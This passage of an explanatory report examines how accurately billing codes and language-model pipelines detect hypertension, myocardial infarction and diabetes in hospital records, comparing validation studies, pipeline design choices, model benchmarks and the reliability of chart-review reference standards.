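| Diabetes: sensitivity | 85.1% | 85.2% | 89.7% |
| Diabetes: specificity | 99.6% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
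| Diabetes: PPV | 97.6% | 95.8% | 95.1% |

Specificity was at least 97.5% for every condition in every cohort. Sensitivity was lower in 2022 than in 2003 for 16 of the 17 conditions, all except diabetes. Some declines were steeper than the one for hypertension. Sensitivity fell from 80.0% to 14.6% for kidney disease and from 45.5% to 5.9% for depression.

Out of every 1,000 patients in the 2022 cohort, the nurses found 444 with hypertension. The codes flagged 145, and about 131 of those flags were correct. A hypertension code is therefore good evidence that a patient has the condition, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the patient doesn't, because more than a third of the patients without a code had hypertension. For diabetes, the nurses found 189 patients per 1,000, and the codes identified about 170 of them.

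Sensitivity can fall because coders record a condition less often or because reviewers find it more often in the charts. Both seem to have happened with hypertension. The published accuracy figures imply that the nurses found it in about 30% of patients in 2003 and 49% in 2015, while the share with a code rose only from about 22% to 26%. After 2015, the share with a code fell to 14.5%, but the nurses still found hypertension in 44%. The nurses found infarction in 11% to 13% of patients throughout, while the share with a code fell from about 8% to 3% and then recovered to 5%.

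Stomach and duodenal ulcers show how misleading the trend can be. Sensitivity dropped from 39.6% in 2003 to 1.3% in 2015, but the share of patients with a code stayed near 1%. By the same calculation, the share of patients the nurses counted as having ulcers rose from about 2% to 32%. Ulcers did not become that much more common, so the nurses probably counted something broader in the later charts. The authors describe the review process as consistent and mention only slight changes to the definitions of ulcers and depression, both after 2015.

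### New and old infarctions

The infarction figures include both new and past infarctions, because the nurses used the Charlson definitions. The coding rules treat the two very differently. A new infarction that brings someone to hospital is normally the diagnosis most responsible for the stay, so a coder can hardly leave it out. Coding an old infarction that needs no new treatment is optional. The 39.8% sensitivity in 2022 is therefore probably an average of a high figure for new infarctions and a much lower one for old ones. The study does not report them separately, so it gives no reason to think that codes miss 60% of the people who come to hospital with a heart attack.

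A researcher counting new infarctions would leave out I25.2, as Tonelli and colleagues did, and might accept I21 or I22 only as the main diagnosis. Requiring a main diagnosis excludes infarctions that were incidental to the stay, but it can also exclude real new ones. If a patient has an infarction after a hip operation, the hip problem may remain the main diagnosis, with the infarction recorded as diagnosis type 2. A researcher studying medical history would also want I25.2, but coders are often not required to enter it.

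American coding rules can also cause a search to miss cases. *Myocardial Infarction Coding Guidelines* (2025), which the health insurer McLaren Health Plan wrote for doctors in its network, assigns a Z code to patients who are still being treated for the infarction after the 28-day acute period. Z codes cover reasons for care other than a current disease. Patients get I25.2 only once treatment is over. If the only available record were a sixth-week visit by a patient still being treated, a search for I21, I22 and I25.2 would miss that patient.

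### Searching earlier years

Suppose Pike has a hip replacement next year, and the coder leaves out her old infarction because it does not affect her care. A researcher who has only the record of that operation will miss the infarction, but one who also has the previous year's records will find I21.4 from her first stay. The look-back period is how far before the current stay a case definition searches. Searching earlier stays helps because each one gives a coder another chance to record a long-term condition, and because a condition that was optional to code during one stay may have been the main diagnosis in another.

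The three-cohort study tested this by adding one, three and five earlier years of hospital codes for the 2022 cohort. The table gives sensitivity, then specificity.

| Earlier years searched | Hypertension | Infarction | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5%, 97.5% | 39.8%, 99.3% | 89.7%, 98.9% |
| One | 51.3%, 92.7% | 48.8%, 98.7% | 94.9%, 97.6% |
| Three | 62.1%, 90.5% | 53.3%, 97.9% | 95.8%, 96.6% |
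| Five | 66.3%, 89.3% | 56.8%, 97.8% | 95.9%, 96.2% |

Searching five years of codes more than doubles their sensitivity for hypertension, but the share of patients without hypertension whom the codes wrongly flag rises from 2.5% to 10.7%. More than half of the gain in sensitivity comes from the first extra year.

But these gains look too large for the whole cohort. According to the supplement, the codes flagged 26.6% of patients as having hypertension after five earlier years were added, while the nurses found it in 44.4%. Even if every flag were correct, sensitivity could not exceed 60%, so the reported 66.3% must describe a different group. The accuracy figures imply that about 52% of that group had hypertension, which would fit if it included only patients with earlier hospital stays. If 87% of the flags are correct, as the study reports, sensitivity in the whole cohort would be about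 52%. That is still a large improvement on 29.5%, but the codes would miss nearly half of the patients with hypertension.

The loss of specificity may be smaller than it looks, because the nurses reviewed only the current stay. If a patient had a hypertension code three years ago but the current chart doesn't mention hypertension, the old code counts as a false positive. Hypertension rarely disappears, so many of these patients probably still have it. An old code is much less reliable for a condition that can resolve, such as depression.

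A study of first infarctions uses a look-back period for the opposite purpose, to exclude patients who have an infarction code from an earlier year.

### Why predictions of death hardly suffered

The three-cohort study also tested whether the missing codes affect how well a model predicts death in hospital. For each cohort, it compared a statistical model built from the 17 conditions as recorded in the codes with one built from the same conditions as recorded in the nurses' reviews. The comparison used the C-statistic, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. The C-statistic is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

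The models based on codes scored 0.84 in 2003, 0.81 in 2015 and 0.78 in 2022, and those based on chart review scored about the same each time. Adding five earlier years of codes to the 2022 model raised its score only from 0.783 to 0.793. The authors conclude that undercoding had little effect on the predictions. Elsewhere they attribute the decline in scores to undercoding, but the models based on chart review declined too, so differences between the cohorts are a likelier cause. In-hospital mortality, for instance, was 2.6% in 2003 and 7.2% in 2022.

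The predictions may have held up because the coding criteria require coders to record conditions that changed a patient's treatment or prolonged the stay, and these are likely to be the ones that affect survival. Well-controlled hypertension is easy to leave out and does little to help a model predict who will die that week. The result is reassuring for ranking hospital patients by risk but not for counting how many have hypertension, because a model can rank patients well even when two-thirds of the cases are missing.

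### Why coding got worse in Alberta and better in Switzerland

The 2003 charts came from an earlier study by Quan, Li and colleagues (2008), who tested whether ICD-10 had improved on the older ICD-9-CM. They had the same 4,008 charts coded again in ICD-9-CM and compared both sets of codes with a chart review for 32 conditions. Sensitivity was similar for 24 of them. ICD-10's sensitivity was significantly lower for seven and higher for one, and it ranged from 12.7% to 80.8% across the conditions. Quan and colleagues suggested that ICD-10 data might improve as coders gained experience, but in the later Alberta cohorts only the data for diabetes improved.

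The main causes may be rising patient numbers and too little time for coders, according to the three-cohort study. In interviews the study cites, coders described incomplete notes, pressure to finish charts faster, and doctors who use different terms from those in the coding system. Electronic records, which became common after 2003, have probably given coders more text to read for each patient.

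The study did not test any of these explanations, but the diabetes figures help narrow them down. The same coders, under the same pressure and with the same charts, recorded nine in ten cases of diabetes. Overwork or poor notes alone would have affected diabetes too. The rules alone cannot explain the change either, because the 2004 standards already made many codes optional. Most likely, the causes combine, and coders who are short of time enter the mandatory codes and skip the optional ones. Electronic records may also have lowered the measured sensitivity, because if staff copy old diagnoses from one note to the next, reviewers will find more conditions unrelated to the current stay.

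The Swiss results were closer to what Quan and colleagues had hoped for. Swiss hospitals introduced ICD-10 in 1998. *Improved accuracy of co-morbidity coding over time* (Januel, Luthi and colleagues, 2011) compared codes with 3,499 charts from 1999, 2001 and 2003 at three hospitals.

| Sensitivity of Swiss codes | 1999 | 2001 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 49.6% | 66.5% | 76.5% |
| Myocardial infarction | 43.0% | 71.5% | 56.2% |
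| Diabetes without complications | 60.0% | 64.6% | 75.6% |
| Diabetes with complications | 45.2% | 43.0% | 41.3% |

Of these four, only the increase for hypertension was statistically significant. The infarction figures come from 70 or fewer patients a year, so the jump in 2001 may be due to chance. Sensitivity rose for 30 of the 36 conditions in the study, significantly for six of them. The median sensitivity for the Charlson conditions was still only 42.8% in 2003.

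Over the same years, the average number of diagnoses per stay rose from 2.99 to 4.91. Januel and colleagues suggest several reasons. Hospitals hired more professional coders, who gained experience with ICD-10, and the national statistics office issued common rules. Some hospitals also began to be paid according to each patient's diagnosis group, which gave them a financial reason to record more conditions. The study can't separate these effects. Its sample is also incomplete, because the researchers could not find 979 of the 4,500 charts they had selected. For 2003, they could use only 195 of the 500 charts from the smallest hospital.

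The Swiss figures show that hypertension is not inherently harder to code than diabetes. In 2003, Swiss codes found about three-quarters of patients with hypertension and a similar share of those with uncomplicated diabetes, whereas in Alberta's 2022 cohort the shares differed by 60 percentage points. But according to the chart reviews, 31% to 43% of Swiss patients with an infarction code had not had an infarction. Januel and colleagues point out that the charts were sometimes incomplete and that the nurses reviewing them may have missed some diagnoses.

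Results from other countries vary just as widely. Kuang and colleagues found case definitions that passed the 70% threshold for both sensitivity and PPV in Australia, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States as well as Canada. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* (Campbell, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 280 validation studies, 112 of them from the United States and all but two from high-income countries. The interquartile range was 44.0% to 91.4% for sensitivity and 90.0% to 99.6% for specificity. The studies cover very different conditions and kinds of record, so these ranges can't predict accuracy for any one condition or kind of record, but they fit the Alberta pattern of few false positives and an unpredictable number of missed cases.

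A sensitivity figure can also go out of date quickly. In Alberta, sensitivity for hypertension fell by almost half between the 2015 and 2022 cohorts, so correcting recent counts with the 2015 figure would still have greatly underestimated how many patients had hypertension. Campbell and colleagues found that the number of new validation studies has declined since 2021.

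## How a language model turns notes into a yes or no for each patient

A language model answers a question about the text it receives, but case detection requires one answer for each patient, who may have hundreds of notes. Researchers therefore use a pipeline, a fixed series of steps in which each step works on the output of the previous one. Pan and colleagues, at the University of Calgary, describe theirs in enough detail to follow almost all of it. They used it to look for acute myocardial infarction, diabetes and hypertension in 551,095 notes from 3,088 heart patients admitted to hospital in 2015.

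### Discarding most of the text

Running one prompt over all the notes took about 20 hours on the team's equipment. With two prompts for each condition, processing all the notes would have taken about five days, so the team looked for text to leave out.

The notes came in 64 document types, from discharge summaries to logs of blood transfusion reactions. The team drew 200 records at random from each type, or all of them if there were fewer, and asked the model whether each record showed each of the three conditions. A type's relevance score for a condition was the share of "yes" answers. Twenty types had no positive records for any condition. For each condition, the team kept only the types that scored above the 25th percentile. If a patient had no notes of those types, the pipeline counted the patient as free of the condition.

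This step can discard useful notes. If 1% of notes of a given type mention diabetes, a sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none of them, and the type would then score zero. The scores also depend on the model's answers, so a note type the model often gets wrong can look informative. For example, alcohol withdrawal assessments scored as relevant to hypertension but not to the other two conditions. Withdrawal raises blood pressure, so a high reading on one of these forms is weak evidence of hypertension.

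The next filter was a program that kept only the sentences containing at least one keyword. A clinical expert on the team chose the keywords for each condition. The list for hypertension has 11 terms, including "hypertension", "htn", "systolic", "medication" and "weight".

| | Words kept | Document types kept (of 64) | Positive cases retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myocardial infarction | 6.9% | 19 | 93.3% |
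| Diabetes | 29.7% | 27 | 98.5% |
| Hypertension | 37.9% | 31 | 97.9% |

Pan and colleagues also tried a stricter cut-off, the 50th percentile. It reduced the diabetes text to 6.5% of the original words and lost about one more percentage point of positive cases, but for infarction the share of positive cases retained fell to 86.2%.

The last column of the table compares the number of positive patients before and after filtering, but the paper does not specify whether they were positive by the reference standard or by the model. If it was by the reference standard, filtering alone lost 6.7% of the patients with infarctions, which is more than half of those the whole pipeline missed. Filtering can also remove a patient's most informative sentence while keeping the patient in the data.

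The keyword lists and the search method determine which lines of a note reach the model. Doreen Pike's triage note reads "chest tightness since 0300, hx HTN, T2DM". The hypertension list includes "htn", so the line stays in her hypertension text. The diabetes list includes "diabetes" and "dm" but not "T2DM", so a whole-word search would drop the line from her diabetes text. Matching letters inside words would keep it, but would also keep every sentence that contains "admission". Pan and colleagues do not say which kind of search they used. A line that reads only "ramipril 5 mg daily" contains none of the hypertension keywords, so it would not reach the model, even though the prompt tells the model to look for blood pressure drugs.

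Extracting single sentences also removes their context. If a note has the heading "Family history" on one line and "diabetes, MI at 60" on the next, the keyword search may keep the second line without the heading, making a relative's diagnoses look like the patient's.

### Asking the question

The program inserts the remaining text into a prompt and sends it to the model. The infarction prompt includes a request for a yes or no and a warning about the abbreviations "ami", "mi", "stemi" and "non-stemi". The hypertension prompt includes instructions to look for high readings or symptoms, a stated diagnosis, or blood pressure drugs.

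None of the three prompts mentions negation, relatives or dates, so the model has no instructions for handling "no history of hypertension", a father's diabetes or an infarction ten years ago. Listing "mi" as an abbreviation for *acute* infarction may make old infarctions harder to exclude, because doctors use "mi" for both. About 15% of the pipeline's false positives that the team reviewed involved a personal or family history of the condition. The model also occasionally took Synthroid, a thyroid hormone, as a sign of diabetes, and it sometimes classed normal blood pressures such as 112/78 as hypertension, particularly in notes with many readings.

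Pan and colleagues, who used a small model, found that prompts that included the troponin threshold and specific drugs performed worse than simpler ones. They suggest that complex prompts can overwhelm a model.

The wording of a prompt also determines what counts as a case. Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline*. They used Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger and newer model, to search the notes of patients with Rett syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, for diarrhoea caused by the drug trofinetide. Experts had labelled 183 six-month periods from 56 patients.

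| What counts as diarrhoea | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Any note with a diarrhoea keyword (no language model) | 93.6% | 28.2% |
| Any documented diarrhoea, even if treatment controls it | 78.7% | 51.4% |
| Active diarrhoea that causes concern or changes treatment | 63.8% | 71.4% |

The last two rows use the same model and notes and differ only in the definition. The narrower definition gave fewer false positives but missed more cases. The same 183 labels were used to choose this definition and to score it, and it was not significantly more accurate than the other prompts after correction for multiple comparisons. Both prompts outperformed the keyword search by much more than chance could explain.

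A model can also quote passages from the notes as evidence for its answer, which lets a person check it. Pan and colleagues give an example where the model marked several passages as evidence of a myocardial infarction. One of them was "diagnosed with an acute ischemic stroke", which describes damage to the brain, not the heart. Mukherjee and colleagues used a program to check whether the passages their models quoted appeared in the notes. This check can detect invented quotations, but not real ones that don't support the diagnosis, such as the one about the stroke.

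### Turning a reply into a label

Models often reply in sentences, so a program has to convert each reply into a label. The Calgary program checked whether the reply contained "yes", "no" or "no mention". Simple matching can fail because a reply may contain more than one of these or none, and because "no" also appears inside "diagnosis".

Mukherjee and colleagues benchmarked 46 models and used another language model to convert their replies to yes or no. Even so, 3.99% of the answers were missing because the model had refused, returned nothing or written something that could not be read as a yes or no. Most of the missing answers came from four older models. One of them, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1, gave no usable answer in 65% of cases. Its F1 was 0.59 when the researchers ignored the missing answers and 0.05 when they counted them as wrong. GPT-4 had 87 missing answers because three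 notes were too long for it.

Newer software can force a model to choose from a fixed set of answers. Palacios and colleagues did this for 17 other symptoms and signs and got valid answers for all but 7 of 60,537 note-symptom pairs. They counted those 7 as negative. Any pipeline needs a rule for missing answers, because counting them as "no" lowers sensitivity and excluding them can make a poor model look good.

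### Comparing test results with thresholds

For each condition, Pan and colleagues wrote an extra prompt asking the model to list all the glucose, blood pressure or troponin values in the text. An ordinary program then compared these values with the usual diagnostic limits for glucose (11.1 mmol/L) and blood pressure (140/90), and with a threshold of 14 ng/L for troponin. Using a program for the comparison makes sense because the language model did not compare numbers reliably.

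The program still depends on the list it receives from the model. In the paper's diabetes example, the model listed the patient's weight, height and insulin dose along with the glucose readings. A program that treated every number above 11.1 as high glucose would have counted the weight. The list also included glucose readings of 93 and 83 mmol/L. The model had copied these correctly from the note, where someone had probably left out the decimal points.

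Units are another source of error. In the infarction example, the model correctly extracted a troponin of 1.16 ng/mL. That equals 1,160 ng/L, far above the threshold of 14 ng/L, but a program that ignored the units would compare 1.16 with 14 and answer "no". Pan and colleagues do not say whether their program converted units. On their own, the extracted values identified 25.9% of patients with hypertension, 1.5% of those with diabetes and 0.1% of those with infarctions. Pan and colleagues explain that clinical notes usually leave out laboratory results. Unconverted units might also have contributed to the low figure for infarction. A laboratory database that stores each result with its unit would be a safer source than values extracted from notes by a model.

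Even a correctly extracted value may not establish the diagnosis. The cited blood pressure standard applies to a 24-hour average, but a note may contain a single reading from a patient in pain.

### Combining the answers for each patient

The pipeline now has a set of answers for each patient and must reduce them to one. The simplest rule is to flag the patient if any note is positive. That rule suits a condition that staff mention only once, but it also gives every note a chance to produce a false positive. If the model wrongly answers "yes" for a share e of the notes of people without the condition, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false "yes" in n notes is:

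1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

At an error rate of 1% per note, this formula gives the 83% chance of at least one error mentioned earlier for 178 notes, and a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) for 40 notes. Discarding irrelevant notes therefore lowers the chance of an error as well as saving time, because it reduces n, the number of notes.

Requiring two positive notes would lower the figure from 33% to 6%, but the pipeline would then miss patients whose condition appears in only one note. It would miss Pike's hypertension, for example, if only the triage note recorded it. Copied text also weakens the two-note rule, since one misleading sentence can appear in several notes.

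Pan and colleagues write that they "combined the labels for each document" and merged the results into a yes or no for each patient, but they do not fully state their rule. Specificity for hypertension rose slightly, from 32.1% to 32.6%, when they added the blood pressure values. If a "yes" from either prompt had been enough, adding the values could only have increased the number of false positives. Either the rule was more complicated, or the figures came from separate runs of the model, which could differ because the team used a temperature of 0.5, a setting that makes the model choose its words partly at random. Without the exact rule, other researchers cannot reproduce the pipeline or tell how many of its false positives came from single notes and how many from merging.

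Palacios and colleagues flag a patient for a six-month period if any note in it is positive, but they count a note as positive only if two separate readings agree. If each reading had an independent error rate of 1%, both would be wrong about one note in 10,000, and only 0.4% of patients with 40 notes would be false positives. The real benefit is probably smaller, because both readings came from Claude Opus 4.6 with different instructions, and the model can misread the same sentence twice. For the 17 other symptoms and signs, clinicians agreed with 92 of the 102 answers they checked. In most of the ten disagreements, the model treated something from the patient's history as current.

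### Why the Calgary team chose a small model

Pan and colleagues chose Mistral-7B-OpenOrca, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), partly for privacy and partly because of limited memory. They ran it inside the secure computing environment of Alberta's health authority, so the notes never left that environment. Their graphics processor had only 16 GB of memory. At the common two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB, which leaves little room for a larger one.

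They compared four models that could run on this equipment, using ten questions that they had written themselves.

| Model | Correct answers | Time for all ten questions |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 9 | 552 seconds |
| Mistral-7B-OpenOrca | 8 | 31 seconds |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 7 | 63 seconds |
| BioMedLM | 1 | 27 seconds |

Phi answered one more question correctly than Mistral but took almost 18 times as long, which would have turned a 20-hour run into about two weeks. Choosing Mistral for its speed was therefore reasonable. Ten questions are enough to rule out BioMedLM on accuracy but too few to rank the other three models, since the Wilson interval for 8 correct answers out of 10 runs from 49% to 94%. The questions also barely tested for the errors that later caused trouble. One tested whether the model recognised that a note ruled out two conditions, but none asked about an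 old infarction. In the only question that mentioned family history, it was a reason to suspect the disease.

Both constraints have eased where hospitals can afford newer equipment or have suitable contracts. Bai and colleagues ran models with 70 billion and 120 billion parameters on a local workstation with two graphics cards totaling 192 GB of memory. Stanford University gives researchers access to commercial models through a service approved for identifiable patient records. *Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline* used this service to run GPT-5 on notes from patients with lymphedema, a chronic swelling.

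### How much difference the model makes

In November 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published the largest comparison. They used 180 admission notes from the NIH's own hospital and 200 discharge notes from a hospital in Boston. They tested 46 models on 29 conditions, with a separate prompt for each condition in each note, which made about 507,000 prompts in all. The conditions include diabetes and hypertension but not myocardial infarction. The reference labels were fairly weak because only one trainee labelled each note. The table shows some of the models, with results pooled over all the conditions.

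| Model | Parameters | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | 0.5 billion | 100.0% | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 75.9% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 78.5% | 65.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 75.8% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 75.6% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o | Not published | 64.4% | 78.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | Not published | 66.2% | 78.5% |

The smallest Qwen model answered "yes" to almost everything, so its PPV of 15.1% matched the average prevalence of the 29 conditions in the notes. Larger models improved mainly by giving fewer false positives. Among the downloadable models, a tenfold increase in parameters multiplied the odds that a "yes" was correct by about 3.6, but the odds of finding a true case by only about 1.06. Size made little further difference among the largest models. The best models of every family had similar F1 scores,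 between 0.70 and 0.73, though Llama 3.3 found more of the cases, while GPT-4o and Claude gave fewer false positives.

Hypertension was the easiest condition, with an F1 of 0.93 for both the GPT and the Claude models. The Calgary pipeline, by contrast, wrongly flagged about two-thirds of patients without hypertension. The two studies used models of different sizes, and their tasks also differed. The NIH labels recorded whether the note documented hypertension, so a model that found "HTN" in the text was usually right. The Calgary reference standard came from a separate registry, which could disagree with the notes. In addition, half of the patients in the NIH study had hypertension, and a high prevalence raises F1.

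The results do not show how well the models can separate current conditions from past ones, because the NIH prompt did not tell them to. Nearly all the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the benchmark is better evidence about the effect of model size than about what current models can do.

Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, found a similar effect of size in a much larger group. They compared several downloadable models with a chart review of 10,659 adults admitted to a Calgary hospital between 2017 and 2022. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, had a sensitivity of 97% but a PPV of only 40%. Llama 3, with 70 billion, had almost the same sensitivity, 96%, and a PPV of 70%. Phi 4, which is between them in size, had a sensitivity of 81% and a PPV of 77%, so size does not determine the balance between missed cases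 and false positives. These figures are averages across conditions, and results varied considerably from one condition to another, so a team that needs to detect diabetes, for example, would have to test its model on diabetes.

### Results from newer models

Models released since 2025 make fewer errors, but many are of the same kinds as before. Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026), in *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, tested how well GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, could decide which of 17 symptoms and signs, such as weakness or falls, appeared in each of 100 neurology notes. A neurologist and a pre-medical student labelled the same notes independently. The neurologist then settled their disagreements to create the reference standard, a method that favours the neurologist's own score.

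| Average over 17 symptoms and signs | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist | 77.6% | 92.0% |
| Pre-medical student | 79.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 85.2% | 59.9% |
| ClinPhen, a rule-based program | 58.7% | 72.3% |

GPT-5.2 missed far fewer findings than either person but gave more false positives. The researchers reviewed all 83 of its false positives and judged that 45 were probably correct, because the note contained evidence that the human readers had missed. In another 16, the model misread a negation or counted a symptom that had resolved. For example, it marked ataxia (poor coordination) as present when the note read "No ataxia". The model based 12 on weak evidence, 6 on past problems and 4 on a drug. Accepting the 45 as correct would raise the pooled PPV from about 76% to 89%. But the review could only raise the PPV, because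 it didn't recheck the positive answers already scored as correct. The researchers kept the original scores.

Accuracy is also lower for sicker patients. In *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring*, Borcard, Calek and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to calculate the Charlson score, including points for age, from the German-language diagnosis lists of 200 patients at a Zurich orthopaedic hospital. They counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the score the experts had agreed on. Accuracy ranged from 34% to 79%, depending on the model and on whether the prompt included scoring guidelines. Pairs of experts working independently gave the same score for 84% to 89% of patients.

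GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable model that the hospital ran on its own computers, had the highest score, 78.5% with the guidelines. It scored 72% without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-5 scored 69.5% with the guidelines and 74.5% without. Both models were right at least 98% of the time for the healthiest quarter of patients, but only 34% to 56% of the time for the sickest quarter. Sicker patients have more conditions, and one wrong decision usually makes the total wrong. If a model judged each of the 17 conditions correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all of them right for only 71% of patients.

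In the Swiss study, the diagnosis list was too vague to support a single score in 22% to 32% of the disagreements between the models and the experts. For example, a list might mention kidney failure without giving its stage. A better model could not supply the stage, but it could report that it was missing.

Current models rarely leave a question unanswered when the answer is uncertain. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) filled in a heart registry for 25 patients, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for complex questions and the older Claude Haiku 3.5 for simpler ones. Two of the four authors work for the company that conducted the study, and the other two advise it. For each question, the models received only the documents that trained staff had selected as relevant. The prompt included an instruction to leave a question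 unanswered if the answer was uncertain, but the models did so for only 1% of questions, even though 9% of their answers were wrong. They were right about diabetes and hypertension in every patient. For a history of myocardial infarction, accuracy was 68%, with a Wilson interval of roughly 48% to 83%.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a design in which the model searches the patient's whole record with software tools instead of receiving text that a filter has selected. The questions, such as whether an event had happened within a certain period or whether staff had followed a protocol, were harder than simple case detection. The model could answer yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", one for missing data and one for medical ambiguity. The 16 systems chose the right answer in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. All of them gave a definite answer to undecidable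 cases more often than they declined to answer decidable ones, so a hospital could not rely on them to pick out the records that need a human reader.

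## Reference standards and what happens when they are wrong

Researchers score a language model or a set of codes by comparing its results with labels they treat as correct. If a patient's label is wrong, a correct result counts as an error. Some widely used labels are wrong so often that even a flawless method would score poorly.

### Where the labels come from

In a protocol-based chart review, trained readers apply written definitions to each patient's record. The Alberta nurses worked this way. According to Pan, for all three cohorts they trained, tested how well they agreed with each other, and then examined the full charts. Such readers see far more than a coder's summary, but they can find only what someone wrote down.

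A clinical registry is a database in which staff record a fixed set of details about every patient who has a particular disease or procedure. The Calgary pipeline study took its labels from a registry of heart patients. Registry staff may learn of a diagnosis from the patient or the cardiologist, so the registry and the notes can each include conditions that the other omits.

In specialist adjudication, several experts judge each case separately and then settle their differences. Borcard and colleagues had two orthopaedic surgeons and a chiropractor score every patient and then agree on a consensus score. Adjudication suits conditions such as myocardial infarction, where the diagnosis depends on weighing troponin results, symptoms and heart tracings together, but it is slow, which keeps samples small.

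Billing codes cost almost nothing and exist for every hospital stay. But a study that uses them as the reference standard cannot show whether a model is more accurate than the codes, because it assumes the codes are correct.

Most studies of language models use reference standards made by people who read the notes. *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics*, a review of 40 studies, found that 33 used labels made by people. Clinicians did the labelling in 22 of these and trained non-experts, such as medical students, in 10. The remaining study gave no details of who did the labelling.

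### Documented, active or real

A label can indicate whether the record documents the condition, whether the condition is active now, or whether the patient actually has or has had it, and these often differ.

| Situation | Documented? | Active now? | Real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doreen Pike's hip replacement next year, with notes that mention her infarction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Diabetes that no doctor has yet diagnosed | No | Yes | Yes |
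| "HTN" copied forward from a mistaken entry in an old note | Yes | No | No |

A public dataset from 2008, which researchers still use to test software on clinical text, has separate labels for what a note states and what a reader would infer from it. Experts labelled 1,237 discharge summaries of overweight and diabetic patients for obesity and related diseases. *Comparison of MetaMap and cTAKES for entity extraction in clinical notes* explains that the "textual" labels rest only on explicit statements and mark each disease as present, absent, questionable or unmentioned. For the "intuitive" labels, the experts used their own judgement. A summary that lists metformin and high glucose but never names diabetes could therefore have a textual label of "unmentioned" and a positive intuitive label.

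Even the textual labels do not record timing, because "present" includes any disease that the patient "has/had", so an infarction from ten years ago gets the same label as one from last night. They do separate notes that rule out a disease from notes that never mention it, a distinction that most yes-or-no labels lose.

To learn whether patients have a condition, researchers need evidence that does not depend on a doctor's diagnosis. *Validity and Predictors of Medical Claims Coding for the Identification of Patients* checked obesity codes against measured body mass index, counting anyone with an index of 30 or more as obese. This standard can identify cases that no one diagnosed. However, it is available only for people who were weighed and measured, and few diseases have such a simple test. Blood glucose is nearly as simple a test for diabetes, but patients whose diabetes is well treated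 may have normal readings.

The reference standard should match the model's intended use. A model that scores well at identifying diagnoses documented in notes may be unsuitable for counting the people who really have diabetes or for finding new infarctions.

### How well reviewers agree

The usual check on human labels is to have two people read the same charts independently. Suppose two nurses look for hypertension in 100 charts. Both answer "yes" for 40 and both answer "no" for 45. The first nurse alone answers "yes" for 5, and the second alone for 10. They agree on 85% of the charts, but they would agree on some charts even if both guessed.

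Cohen's kappa allows for this. The first nurse answered "yes" for 45% of charts and the second for 50%. If their answers were unrelated, both would answer "yes" for 0.45 × 0.50, or 22.5%, and both would answer "no" for 0.55 × 0.50, or 27.5%. They would therefore agree on 50% by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that they achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

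Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It also depends on how common the condition is. If both nurses had answered "yes" for 3 charts and "no" for 82, with the same 15 disagreements, they would still agree on 85%, but chance agreement would be 81% and kappa would be only 0.21.

The Alberta nurses did well by this measure. Pan gives these figures:

| | Nurses | Agreement |
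|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 2 | Kappa above 0.81 for 17 conditions, above 0.61 for 10 more and above 0.41 for another 4 |
| 2015 | 6 | Kappa above 0.8 |
| 2022 | 6 | Kappa above 0.72 for 15 conditions and above 0.63 for the other 2 |

Readers who share a training course and a protocol can make the same mistakes, so their labels can be wrong even when agreement is high. The nurses in the 2015 study agreed closely, yet their labels imply that about a third of patients had stomach or duodenal ulcers, which is hard to believe.

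Other measures of agreement can also overstate how consistent reviewers are. Borcard and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.97 between their experts, meaning that 97% of the variation in scores came from differences between patients. But pairs of these experts gave exactly the same score only 84% to 89% of the time. The correlation is higher because small disagreements barely lower it, and because the study deliberately included patients ranging from healthy to very ill, which raises it.

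The NIH benchmark of 46 models has no figure for agreement between annotators, because no notes were labelled by both of them. A medical student labelled the notes from the NIH hospital, and a radiology resident labelled those from Boston. A radiologist with more than 30 years of experience supervised both and spot-checked their work. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that such checking is no substitute for measuring agreement or for review by specialists.

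Each reader also labelled notes from only one hospital, so differences between the readers can't be separated from differences between the hospitals. The student found peptic ulcer disease in 4.4% of the NIH patients, and the resident found it in 23.5% of the Boston patients. The patients and the types of note differed, so some of the gap may be real. But if the resident used a looser definition, a model that correctly applied the stricter one would have had lower measured sensitivity on the Boston notes. Having both readers label the same fifty notes would have helped to show whether their definitions differed.

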